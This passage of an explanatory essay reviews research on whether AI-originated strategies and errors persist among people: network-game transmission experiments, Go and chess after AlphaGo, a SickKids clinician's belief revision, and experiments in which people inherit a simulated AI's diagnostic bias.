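The group describes the 2022 effect as short-lived on its project page, *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development), and says its further work explores how machine-made behaviour might persist. The next experiment therefore looked for conditions that favour persistence rather than repeating the first.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, gave players larger networks and ten moves. Players could see only the arrows leading out of their current node. A cautious player who avoided losses could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who accepted three losses of 50 points reached a part of the network where each remaining move could earn 400, so the maximum total was 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.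 The researchers discarded the roughly 9% of networks in which a simple cautious strategy beat a simple loss-seeking one.

The machine players found the better strategy by trial and error on 1,000 networks, in about five minutes. People completed six networks in the same time. More practice might not have helped them much, since they avoided losses more strongly over the six attempts.

The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. From the second generation on, each participant tried two networks alone and then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation. The participant chose one of these players and watched that player's solutions to four networks, repeating each solution and then attempting the same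 network alone. The participant then solved four new networks, and the experimenters recorded these moves for the next generation. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation used the machines' strategy. Nine of these populations kept it to the end, and the other six lost it. In the 15 human-only populations, only one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it from that person.

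Most participants (86.7%) chose the highest scorer on their list as their teacher, a tendency called payoff bias. In the generation after the machines, 90% chose a machine. By the last generation, every participant's line of teachers led back to a machine.

After watching their chosen player, 39.8% of participants in the machine populations could state the strategy in writing, compared with 1.9% in the human-only populations. One wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves". A more cautious player objected that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". Participants later in the chain did not see these notes, so the strategy spread only through demonstrations. Nobody got the same network twice as a new problem, so learners had to pick up a general rule rather than memorize a route.

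The researchers counted a population as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so only one of its eight members had to use it. The count of nine out of 15 populations therefore makes the strategy seem more secure than it was, and average scores give a fuller picture.

| Average score | Populations that began with machines | Human-only populations | Difference |
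|---|---|---|---|
| First generation after the machines | 1,886 | 1,482 | 405 |
| Fourth generation after the machines | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 |

The machines' remaining influence therefore fell by more than 40% in three steps. The machine populations got slightly worse, and the human-only populations improved by somewhat more.

The six losses also happened within those three steps, a rate of about 16% of the remaining populations per step. If that rate continued, half of the nine survivors would lose the strategy within another four generations. The rate might well fall, since populations with only one or two users of the strategy would tend to lose it first. But, as with the dark-room studies, the experiment was too short to rule out a gradual loss.

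### Why the results differed

The researchers changed many things at once, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the cause.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine players | One, in the second of eight places | Three of the eight players in the first generation |
| Whom a person learned from | The one player before her | One of five candidates, chosen by score |
| What she could see of the network | All of it | Only the next possible moves |
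| Practice with what she saw | Watched a route once, then entered her own | Watched, repeated and retried four solutions |
| Benefit of the machine's approach | About 31 points for the next person | Up to 650 points over the cautious maximum |

A simple calculation suggests that choosing by score was very important. Suppose that someone who watches the strategy learns it 40% of the time, close to the share of participants who could state it. If each generation has one learner, who can copy only the player before her, the strategy has about a 3% chance (0.4⁴) of surviving four steps.

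Suppose each generation has eight learners, and each learner sees five of the eight previous players. If only one previous player uses the strategy, a learner has a 62.5% chance of seeing that player. The chance of seeing at least one user is 89% if there are two and 98% if there are three. If learners always copy a user when they see one, and nobody rediscovers the strategy, it survives four steps in about 90% of populations that start with three machines and about 80% of those that start with one.

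Having more learners produces this result only if they choose their teachers by score. If the eight learners picked their teachers at random, the strategy would survive in fewer than 8% of populations, even with three machines at the start. Choosing by score lets one good player teach several people, which makes up for those who fail to learn. The real populations lost the strategy more often than this calculation implies, perhaps because some participants ignored the scores and others applied the strategy inconsistently.

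The number of machines probably mattered less, since varying it between one and five made little difference in Brinkmann and colleagues' simulations. Access to several teachers may help even without scores. Derex and colleagues describe a study in which people passed information on better after learning once from each of two demonstrators than twice from the same one.

The advantage also differed in size and visibility. In the 2022 study, the next person gained 31 points, less than a quarter of what a single good move could earn. She saw only one score and could not compare it with anything until she had finished her own route. In the 2026 study, the better strategy could earn almost a third more than the most the cautious strategy could earn, and participants saw the candidates' scores next to their own before choosing.

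The demonstrations also differed in what players could learn from them. In the 2022 experiment, players could already see every arrow, so the algorithm's route taught them nothing new about the network. In the 2026 experiment, the region with the 400-point moves stayed hidden until someone accepted the losses, and players could learn that it existed by watching a machine.

### Three conditions for persistence

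Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can lastingly change how people solve problems if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can easily recognize its advantage. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development goes further in a press release, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), saying that a strategy can spread and last only if it meets all three conditions.

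A behaviour that starts with an AI model can spread even if it is obvious. An office can easily adopt an obvious layout because a chatbot suggested it, though the chatbot may then have little lasting influence. The behaviour doesn't always need a visible advantage either, since people may adopt it out of conformity or because it has official standing.

For strategies that compete on results, the pilot studies show how narrow the range can be between those people can't learn and those they find without help. The researchers ran ten rounds of pilots before they had a suitable task. In an early round, only four of ten participants could reproduce or describe the strategy, even after explicit instruction. When the researchers simplified the task, most participants learned the strategy, but some discovered it on their own. Hiding the network and redesigning its rewards made the strategy hard to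 find yet learnable, and in the last pilot nine of 20 participants imitated it without error. The experiment shows that a machine's strategy can persist after the machine is gone, but the researchers designed the task to make this possible. It is still unknown how many machine discoveries in workplaces fall within the same range.

The simulations varied conditions that the experiment held fixed. They ran for 20 generations of 20 agents, with five machines in the first generation. Each simulated person made ten attempts at the problem and tried the better approach about 1% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that one such try in a thousand succeeds. The simulated people in all 20 generations would then together have about a 4% chance of finding the strategy. Five machines that made 1,000 attempts each, using the better approach in half of them, would have a 92% chance.

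However, discovering the strategy did not ensure that it would spread and last. Each simulated learner chose a teacher with a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the teacher's score and a higher τ means that scores influence the choice less. The learner then acquired the teacher's strategy with a fixed probability. When that probability was low, the strategy failed to spread or soon disappeared. It did even worse when τ was higher or when random noise made the scores misleading.

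Choosing high scorers to copy mattered most when machines were present only at the start. If machines stayed in every generation, people could keep relearning the strategy from them. An office might therefore use a chatbot's good advice for years without anyone noticing which colleagues apply it best. If the provider then retired the chatbot, newcomers would have to recognize those colleagues and learn from them.

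A simpler simulation in the 2022 study also distinguishes persistence from continued exposure. When there was one algorithm near the start of the chain, its benefit always faded, and faded faster when agents preferred solutions that matched their own bias. Performance stayed higher when algorithms and people were randomly mixed throughout the chain.

The 2022 results suggest that real people who have learned the better strategy might still go back to the cautious one because it feels more natural. The 2026 simulations leave out this important possibility. Their agents can fail to learn the better strategy, but they always use it once they have acquired it, whether from a teacher or by themselves.

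### Drift towards what people find natural

Under an older theory, the 2022 result is the normal one. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, describes a process in which people acquire a behaviour by observing others who acquired it in the same way. Their observations are always incomplete, so they fill the gaps with what they expect. If they share expectations, their small distortions add up, and the behaviour gradually comes to reflect those expectations.

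*Theoretical and empirical evidence for the impact of inductive biases* (Griffiths, Kalish and Lewandowsky, 2008) derives this result mathematically for idealized learners and reports the same pattern in experiments with people. Participants converged on ideas that fitted their biases, whatever the first person in the chain had seen. If that held for everything people take from AI models, no retired model would have any influence in the long run.

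Cultural attraction is a broader version of the idea. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) argues that people partly reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. For example, a student who sees a spelling mistake on the board writes the word correctly in her notes. When many people alter a trait in the same direction, its versions cluster around a typical form, called an attractor. The trait can then be stable across a group even though nobody copies it exactly.

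Attraction differs from content bias in the selection-theory sense, though Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, accept that both can operate at once. Suppose a chatbot suggests a nine-part report. Under content bias, analysts who have seen both a nine-part and a three-part report choose to copy the shorter one. Under attraction, an analyst who has seen only the nine-part report remembers it as having three parts and writes a three-part report. The office ends up with short reports either way, but only under attraction does an analyst create a version that nobody showed her.

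People can turn information into a rule. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), four-generation chains began with short texts about dangers to one group of imaginary creatures, such as berries that were poisonous to them, and new norms emerged. Similarly, a chatbot's warning that a table can mislead on small projects might become an office rule against tables. A search for the chatbot's original wording would then miss its influence.

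Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, measured how much people's expectations hold back a behaviour that has a clear best version. In their experiment, 1,000 people in chains of ten designed virtual arrowheads for a hunting game. Each saw the previous person's design for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations and submitted a final one. Another 250 people only rebuilt the design they saw and received no score, which showed the shape people naturally drifted towards.

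The model behind the experiment predicts that a chain settles at

μ + b(θ* − μ),

where μ is the natural design, θ* is the best one, and b lies between 0 and 1. The estimate of b was about one third, so designs moved only a third of the way from the natural shape to the best one. For instance, the natural length was 107.5 pixels. If the best length were 75, a chain would settle at about 96. In the model, this means that each learner's expectations pulled the design back about twice as strongly as her testing pushed it forward, relative to the distance from each target. Average scores ranged from 950 out of 1,000 when the best design was close to the natural one to 856 when it was furthest away.

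The 2022 experiment fits this account well. People copied one predecessor, the algorithm's routes conflicted with their habits, and its influence faded within a few steps. The 2026 result is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the account, because the final outcome depended heavily on who was in the first generation. Nine of the 15 populations with machines ended with a strategy that people found unnatural, compared with one of the 15 without. The machines' advantage still declined, as one would expect if people's caution continued to discourage the strategy.

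The two accounts are compatible because people in most of these chains could not choose whom to learn from. Thompson and Griffiths left open whether choosing among several people to copy would counteract people's biases or strengthen them. The 2026 experiment suggests that it can counteract them, at least when scores are visible and the better strategy wins by a wide margin. An unintuitive suggestion from a chatbot is therefore likely to fade if each newcomer learns it from whoever sits nearest, and more likely to persist if newcomers can see who gets the best results.

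### How this applies to offices

Hiding the machines' identity made both experiments cleaner but excluded the influence of prestige. In the 2026 experiment, participants could tell the candidates apart only by score and could not see whom others had chosen, so they could not copy the most respected player or the majority. Office workers usually know when a suggestion comes from an AI model, which could make them more or less willing to adopt it. They also see what most of their colleagues do, so conformity could hold back a new strategy.

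The participants also had unusually good reason to teach well, because their bonus depended partly on how well the people who learned from them performed. In an organization, an analyst who works out a better way to assess risks may get nothing for explaining it, and could even benefit from keeping it to herself.

The biggest difference is that players in the 2026 experiment could see which candidate had the higher score before choosing a teacher, often by hundreds of points, while most office work produces no such number. Even when an analyst eventually learns whether her report led to a good decision, she cannot easily separate the effect of the layout from that of the data, the client or luck. Some jobs come close to the laboratory conditions, such as a support team that records how quickly each member resolves similar requests. In such a team, people could plausibly keep using a machine's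 unintuitive method after the machine is gone. With a report layout, colleagues would have little evidence of which version works best, and would probably copy the one they found easiest or saw most often.

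## Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players, unlike most office workers, can see who gets the best results, because every game has a winner. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. DeepMind retired it from competition in 2017. Archives of more than 100,000 games show, move by move, how this community of experts played before AlphaGo appeared and for years after it was retired.

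AlphaGo's play looked strange at first. Brinkmann and colleagues recount that the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its most famous move against Lee.

### A corner point that came back

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them. Games usually open in the corners, where two edges of the board already enclose part of the area. Most professionals claim an empty corner by playing on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge, or on the 3-4 point beside it. A stone on the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge, makes the corner safer but has less influence over the rest of the board.

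The 3-3 point was briefly popular as a first move in the 1960s. Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014) showed in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior* that its use then died out, closely following its win rate. White's 3-3 reply in the corner diagonally opposite a black 4-4 stone also vanished between 1992 and 2015. It returned after AlphaGo, but only as a rare choice, according to Beheim (2025) in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

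Go programs also popularized a more contentious use of the 3-3 point. When Black holds the 4-4 point, White can invade at 3-3, underneath the black stone. White usually gets the corner, and Black gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals used to teach that this was a bad trade for White early in the game, because the wall would help Black in later fights. AlphaGo and its successors invaded early anyway, and professionals took up the move.

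Professionals sometimes reject a move because a respected player criticized it. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, criticized a particular eighth move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate. Professionals soon stopped playing it. Beheim gives this as an example of prestige bias, although other players may have checked the move and agreed with him. A community that drops moves this way can lose some good ones, which a machine could later find.

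### Better moves and newer ones

Professionals mostly play one another, so their average win rate stays at 50% however much they improve. Researchers therefore need an outside standard to measure improvement. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They compared the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. For example, if the program's move gave a 52% chance and the player's gave 49%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The analysis used 58 billion simulated patterns of play, about 10,000 for each move.

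Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves that did not appear in the earlier games studied, and novelty became associated with higher quality. Both changes are clear in the games from 2018 to 2021.

The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo win was not enough to improve human play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) links the improvement to players observing an AI's reasoning processes, rather than only its moves. AlphaGo's published games showed the moves it had played, but later analysis programs also let a player try an alternative and see the estimated chance of winning and the continuation the program predicted.

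Some of the gain could come from memorizing. A move that does not appear in earlier human games may be one the player learned from a program, so novelty alone does not show that players were thinking for themselves. A player can also score well on move quality by reproducing the program's opening without understanding it. A stricter test would look only at positions that neither player could have prepared.

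Indirect evidence suggests that the change goes beyond memorized openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) treats the board as a network of groups of stones and contested areas that depend on one another. It measures strategic tension by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of those dependencies, which rises when many parts of the board affect one another. In a simplified example, two groups that depend only on each other, each with strength 0.5, give a value of 0.5. Three groups that all depend on one another with that strength give a value of 1.

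After AlphaGo, professionals sustained more tightly connected positions, closer to those of Go programs. This differs from ordinary improvement, in which tension falls as human players rise in rank, because they learn to avoid the many local fights that beginners start. Memorizing a few opening sequences would not obviously produce this change, though a good opening can lead to connected positions later.

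### A brief burst in a long history

The shift looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and classified each opening by its first two moves. Players had tried 256 such openings, but the eight most common accounted for 90% of the games.

Beheim compared each period's mix of openings with the previous one's using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence is

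½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The third to fifth moves show a similar pattern. Beheim describes the disruption as modest and short-lived compared with the early twentieth century, when players invented many new openings, or the years after the Second World War, when most of those openings disappeared.

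The divergence measures change from one year to the next, so a return to low values does not mean that players went back to their old openings. Suppose one reply rises from 10% of games to 40% in a single year and stays there. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence rises from zero to about 0.09 that year and returns to zero the next. If the reply instead fell back to 10% the next year, the divergence would be about 0.09 in both years. The single spike in 2018 is therefore what a lasting change would produce, although a slow retreat afterwards could also go unnoticed.

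The openings themselves are better evidence that the change was small. When Beheim mapped games by their first 50 moves, existing clusters of openings expanded a little after AlphaGo, but no new ones formed. This is compatible with the increase in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because players can change many later moves within a familiar opening. The early 3-3 invasion is a change of this kind, and it isn't visible in the first two moves alone.

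Programs that learned entirely by playing themselves arrived at many of the openings that people already used. Beheim takes this as a sign that centuries of human play had found good answers. People would mostly have played those openings anyway, so the machines' recommendations had little effect that could persist.

### Whom players copy

Game records show who played what, but not why. Researchers can still estimate copying biases by testing which facts about the recent past best predict a player's next choice. Beheim and colleagues did this for Black's first move in 31,137 professional games, the latest from 2009. Leaving out interactions and controls, their model was

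log[p/(1 − p)] = α + βx + γy + κq + ηr,

where p is the probability that Black opens on the 4-4 point. Two of the predictors describe the player's own last two years: x is how often he opened there, and q is how often he won when he did. The other two describe all professionals over the same period: y is the move's popularity and r its win rate. The model can separate these influences because players differ in their habits, and because a move's popularity and its success do not always rise together.

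The average player opened on the 4-4 point 53.2% of the time. This rose to 58.7% if he had used it in 60% of his own recent games instead of half, and to 59.0% if 60% of all recent games had opened that way. Popularity added another 2.4 percentage points when the 4-4 opening's win rate was ten points higher than that of the rival 3-4 opening.

These results show that players paid attention to popularity, but they do not establish conformist bias in the narrow sense. With a player's own habits held fixed, a ten-point rise in a move's popularity increased his use of it by less than six points, whereas random copying would have increased it by ten.

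Players differed greatly in how much they followed others. Takemiya Masaki, who succeeded with the 4-4 point around 1970, before it spread, was almost unaffected by what others played. Lee Sedol, who later lost to AlphaGo, was one of those who most closely followed trends among other players. Professionals aged 14 to 18 relied most on those trends and least on their own experience.

The success effect is also ambiguous, because Beheim and colleagues could not tell whether players copied successful moves or successful players who happened to use them.

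In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) tried to separate the two using a database of 3.45 million chess games. Their model starts from random copying, then multiplies the number of games with each move by a weight. For example, if a move has a 20% share and a weight of 1.1, and every other move has a weight of 1, its expected share the next year is 0.22/1.02, or about 21.6%.

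The weight depends on the move's current share, its results among all players, its results among the 50 highest-rated players, and how often those 50 use it. A weight that rises with the move's share indicates conformity, and one that falls as the share rises indicates anti-conformity. Because random copying is the baseline, this tests for conformist bias in the narrow sense.

Lappo and colleagues found different biases in different positions. Players favoured two common replies to the Queen's Pawn opening more when those replies were rarer, a sign of anti-conformity, though the probability of choosing them never differed from random copying by more than about 1.9 percentage points. In the Caro–Kann opening, players gradually abandoned a pawn exchange that had been losing games, which suggests payoff bias. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a small advance by a pawn at the edge of the board became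 more popular after the top 50 players had won with it. Lappo and colleagues call this prestige bias, but they detected it through the top players' results, so followers may have been responding to the wins rather than to the winners' standing.

Strong chess programs had popularized such pawn moves. The top players often employ teams to study the programs' suggestions, so the moves plausibly spread from the programs to elite players and then to everyone else. However, Lappo and colleagues point out that someone might see a move in a top tournament, study it with a program and then adopt it. In their model, that looks the same as copying the elite player.

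Chess players avoid popular moves, whereas Go players had favoured them. One suggested reason is that chess opponents with a program at home can prepare thoroughly for common moves. The Go estimates end seven years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so Go players may since have become less willing to play popular moves.

### Four champions and AlphaZero's concepts

Researchers have to take away a machine's answers and set new problems to find out whether experts can learn an idea from it, rather than a particular move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal representations for concepts, meaning patterns that help explain why it chooses one plan over another. They kept concepts that seemed absent from human play and that they could teach to another AI system.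 For each concept, they collected positions in which that concept determined the best move.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, worked through 36 to 48 of these puzzles each. In the first phase, they tried to solve puzzles on their own. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

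If each phase contained a third of the puzzles, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the player who improved least solved one more puzzle out of 16. All four received the same training, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary in the version published in 2025.

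The positions in the third phase were new, so the players could not have solved them by recalling the earlier answers. But they still missed more than half of the puzzles after training. The experiment is evidence for the first step of transmission, from machine to expert, but it did not test whether the players remembered the concepts months later or could teach them to anyone else.

### The programs that stayed

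After AlphaGo stopped competing, professionals still had access to machines that play like it, because developers soon released strong programs that anyone could run. In terms of the earlier office model, direct uptake from machines did not fall to zero when AlphaGo left. It probably rose, because players could now test moves on a program at home, whereas they had only been able to study AlphaGo's published games.

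The 3-3 invasion could remain common today even if no new professional learned it from another person, because each could have learned it from a program. Game records fit this explanation well. Brinkmann and colleagues report that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games, the players' agreement with a program similar to AlphaGo's successor rose steeply from 2017, the year such programs became public.

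Recent reports suggest that professional Go players are still learning from AI. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train daily with programs such as the open-source KataGo, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes an official match that year in which he still needed a handicap against KataGo. The best human player therefore still has much to learn from the programs and a reason to keep consulting them.

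Players cannot consult a program during a tournament game, so they must rely partly on memory to play as it recommends. But that memory may only need to last from morning study to an afternoon match, which is very different from lasting for years without a refresher. Players also learn what programs recommend from other people. Professionals usually review a game together afterwards, and authors have published books on playing the AI way.

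The persistence is even harder to attribute to AlphaGo in particular. DeepMind published its methods and other developers built on them, so AlphaGo has some influence through its successors. But programs that train themselves tend to converge on similar play. If another company had built the first superhuman program, professionals would probably have learned many of the same moves, perhaps a few years later.

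Moves on which programs disagree would give better evidence. Suppose AlphaGo favoured an opening move that every current program rates as a mistake. If young professionals who never studied AlphaGo's games still play it, they must have learned it from people or written material. If players drop the move soon after programs start rating it as a mistake, they were probably relying on the programs.

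Researchers could also add a program's rating of each move, as it stood on the date of the game, to the regression that Beheim and colleagues used. If a move's popularity still predicted which of several equally rated moves a player chose, that would suggest, though not conclusively, that players copy each other. The move may instead be popular because other players used a program to discover reasons to play it that the rating does not capture.

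The order in which players adopted a move would help with that problem. Professionals discuss their games with their opponents, so the record of who played whom roughly shows who could have learned from whom. A move that spreads from opponent to opponent is probably passing between people, but if it appears among players who have never met within weeks of a new program's release, they probably got it from the program.

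Neither Beheim's records, which run to 2024, nor the 2026 work on strategic tension looks separately at professionals who stopped using programs. In the laboratory, Brinkmann and colleagues could remove the machines and found that the machines' strategy often persisted. The nearest equivalent in Go would be to follow professionals who stop training with programs and measure how quickly their choices diverge from those of colleagues who continue.

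## Clinicians who kept a model's criteria and errors

Professional Go players consult their programs every day, so nobody can tell from their games how much of the programs' play they would keep if they stopped. At a Canadian hospital, a nurse practitioner seems to have changed her practice after watching a model that was not yet advising anyone.

Mandy Rickard leads the hydronephrosis clinic at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. Children with this condition have a blockage in the urinary tract, and some need surgery. Rickard reads their ultrasound images almost daily. She also oversaw a model, built by the doctoral student Lauren Erdman, that predicts how severe a case is. The model was in a silent trial, meaning researchers ran it on new patients without letting it influence their care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and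 care*, Rickard found she could anticipate how the model would classify an image. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

The research team calls this induced belief revision. Contact with a model or its data changes a clinician's judgement, and the change affects her decisions even when no AI is in use. The team distinguishes two forms. In the data-induced form, the clinician develops an intuition while collecting and labelling data. In the model-induced form, she sees so many inputs and outputs that she can predict the model's output for a new case. Only the model-induced form clearly counts as residual influence of the model, because someone who spends months sorting ultrasound images into categories would learn from the work even if nobody ever trained a model on the images.

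SickKids calls the improvement a direct result of Rickard's exposure to the model, and reports no other change to her practice. Chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point fall, which would be about three and a half times its standard error even if each percentage came from only 100 children. But the record covers only one clinician, with no comparison. Rickard also gained three years of experience, and the mix of children coming to the clinic may have changed. If a similar clinician who never saw the model had gone from 80% to 65% over the same period, the model would account for only 7 of the 22 points. Fewer scans are an improvement only if the clinic doesn't miss children who need surgery.

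The case also raises a problem for silent trials. Hospitals use them before testing whether a model's advice improves care, and that test needs clinicians who haven't already adopted the model's criteria. If the advice would cut scans from 80% to 55%, a trial that started with Rickard at 58% would measure a drop of 3 percentage points instead of 25. The SickKids team suggests limiting how much a model under test can influence clinical users, especially where one person provides most of the critical care.

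### A planted error

Experiments can supply the comparison that Rickard's record lacks. For *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease, a diagnostic rule and an AI, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each tissue sample was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and the other half learned the reverse. The description below uses the first version.

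Samples had 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% or 80% dark cells. Some participants saw a simulated AI's label, positive or negative, above each sample. The AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly, but it wrongly labelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells as positive. In the first experiment, these critical samples never appeared among the first ten, which gave people time to start trusting the labels.

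Among the 169 psychology students in that experiment, those with the AI misclassified about two of the ten critical samples on average, compared with fewer than one for those without it. Two further experiments, with 396 people recruited online, tested what happened when the AI was present for only part of the task.

| Group | Errors on critical samples, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
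| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was gone, a little under half of the extra errors remained in the second experiment and nearly all remained in the third. The third experiment had the ten critical samples in 40 trials instead of 60, which may have made the AI's pattern easier to pick up.

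People who began without the AI saw their error rate rise from 7% to 37% as soon as the labels appeared, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to be better protected against the AI's errors. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to protect people either. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used it said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third.

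### A shifted threshold

Medical students might take a diagnostic task more seriously than online volunteers. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the same task to 86 students, half with the AI and half without. While the AI was on, its users misclassified 35% of the critical samples, compared with 1% in the control group. After it was switched off, they still misclassified 26%, compared with 1%, so about three quarters of the gap remained.

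The students also saw new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The rule gave no answer for these, and the AI had never labelled any. Students who had used the AI put 76% of them in the category it had wrongly chosen for the critical samples, compared with 39% for the control group.

Vicente and Matute had earlier considered two explanations for such lingering errors. People might be slow to start looking carefully again once the labels disappear, or they might have learned a new criterion from the AI. The medical students' results favour the second explanation, because careless students should have made errors on the other samples too, and those who had used the AI got almost all of them right.

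Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that the AI's error amounts to a shifted decision threshold. The students were told to call a sample positive if more than 50% of its cells were dark. The AI's labels fit any cut-off between 30% and 40%. A student who moved her cut-off to 35% would get the 40% samples wrong, call the evenly split samples positive, and classify everything else correctly. If she moved it only to 45%, she would get the 40% samples right but still call the evenly split ones positive. Partial shifts like this could explain why the bias was more common on the ambiguous samples.

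On samples that the AI had labelled correctly, people who had used it later made almost no errors, compared with about 2% in the control group. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in skill. But shifting to a lower cut-off also puts the 60% samples further from the boundary, where they are easier to classify, so that shift alone could produce both the gain and the errors.

The published significance tests treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. The two-point gain is therefore much less certain than the main result, which doesn't depend on this assumption. Even if all the errors on critical samples after the AI was removed came from 11 students who got every one wrong, a split of 11 of 43 students against one of 43 would rarely happen by chance.

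The copying bias at work is harder to identify. The students received no feedback on their answers, so they had no results to compare, and they had only one adviser, so there was no majority to follow. Vicente and colleagues suggest prestige, and the instructions presented the AI as a recent system for helping doctors. But everyone read that description, so there was no comparison group without it, and ordinary learning from labelled examples could have shifted the threshold without prestige. Researchers could separate the two explanations by attributing the same labels to a fellow student, much as Zucker varied the standing of the person who gave an estimate.

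### What warnings prevent

If people inherit an AI's errors because they trust it too readily, warning them that it can be wrong might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments with the same kind of task. Of the 175 students in the first, some learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who read the warning but never saw the AI's labels.

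| Experiment and group | Errors on critical samples with the AI on | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| First: told 20% of advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First: told 80% of advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| First: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Second: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
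| Third: warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Warned users had lower error rates than unwarned users in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied. In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. In the third, the warning barely helped while the AI was on, and warned users made about eight times as many errors as people working without the AI.

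Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced the errors people carried over, because warned users no longer differed significantly from those who had never had the AI. However, warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other at that stage either. The averages suggest that the warning halved the excess errors, from 18 percentage points to 9. The experiment is too small to tell whether the remaining 9 points are real.

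The results for ambiguous samples were less encouraging. In the first experiment, people who had been told that 20% of the advice was wrong still followed the AI's bias on 45% of these samples, compared with 54% for people told nothing. In the second, the figures were 59% with the warning and 66% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. A warning may help people reject a label that plainly contradicts what they see, but do little to correct a shifted threshold when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when doctors most need judgement.

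Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they followed its bad advice most often. Lack of information about accuracy therefore does not seem to have been the main problem. Telling students that 20% of the advice was wrong may have worked by making them check the samples more than telling them that 80% was correct did. Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

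All the warnings in the experiments came before people used the AI, so the experiments do not show whether a later warning works. A provider that discovers an error and withdraws a model can only warn users after they have used it, when they may already have adopted its threshold. The warning would probably have to name the specific error and give the correct rule, because a general reminder that AI makes mistakes gives former users no reason to suspect their own judgement.

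Feedback on each answer is another possible remedy, although the evidence is mixed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students could learn a diagnostic criterion that nobody had taught them. When they later worked without help, students who had been told after each case whether they and the AI were right solved 56% of the cases governed by that criterion, compared with 48% for students who had received only advice and 46% for those who had also seen the AI's confidence. But the right answer in all these cases was "positive". Students with feedback did somewhat worse on the other cases, and overall accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The students with feedback may have learned the hidden criterion or just become more inclined to answer "positive".

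### Lost skill

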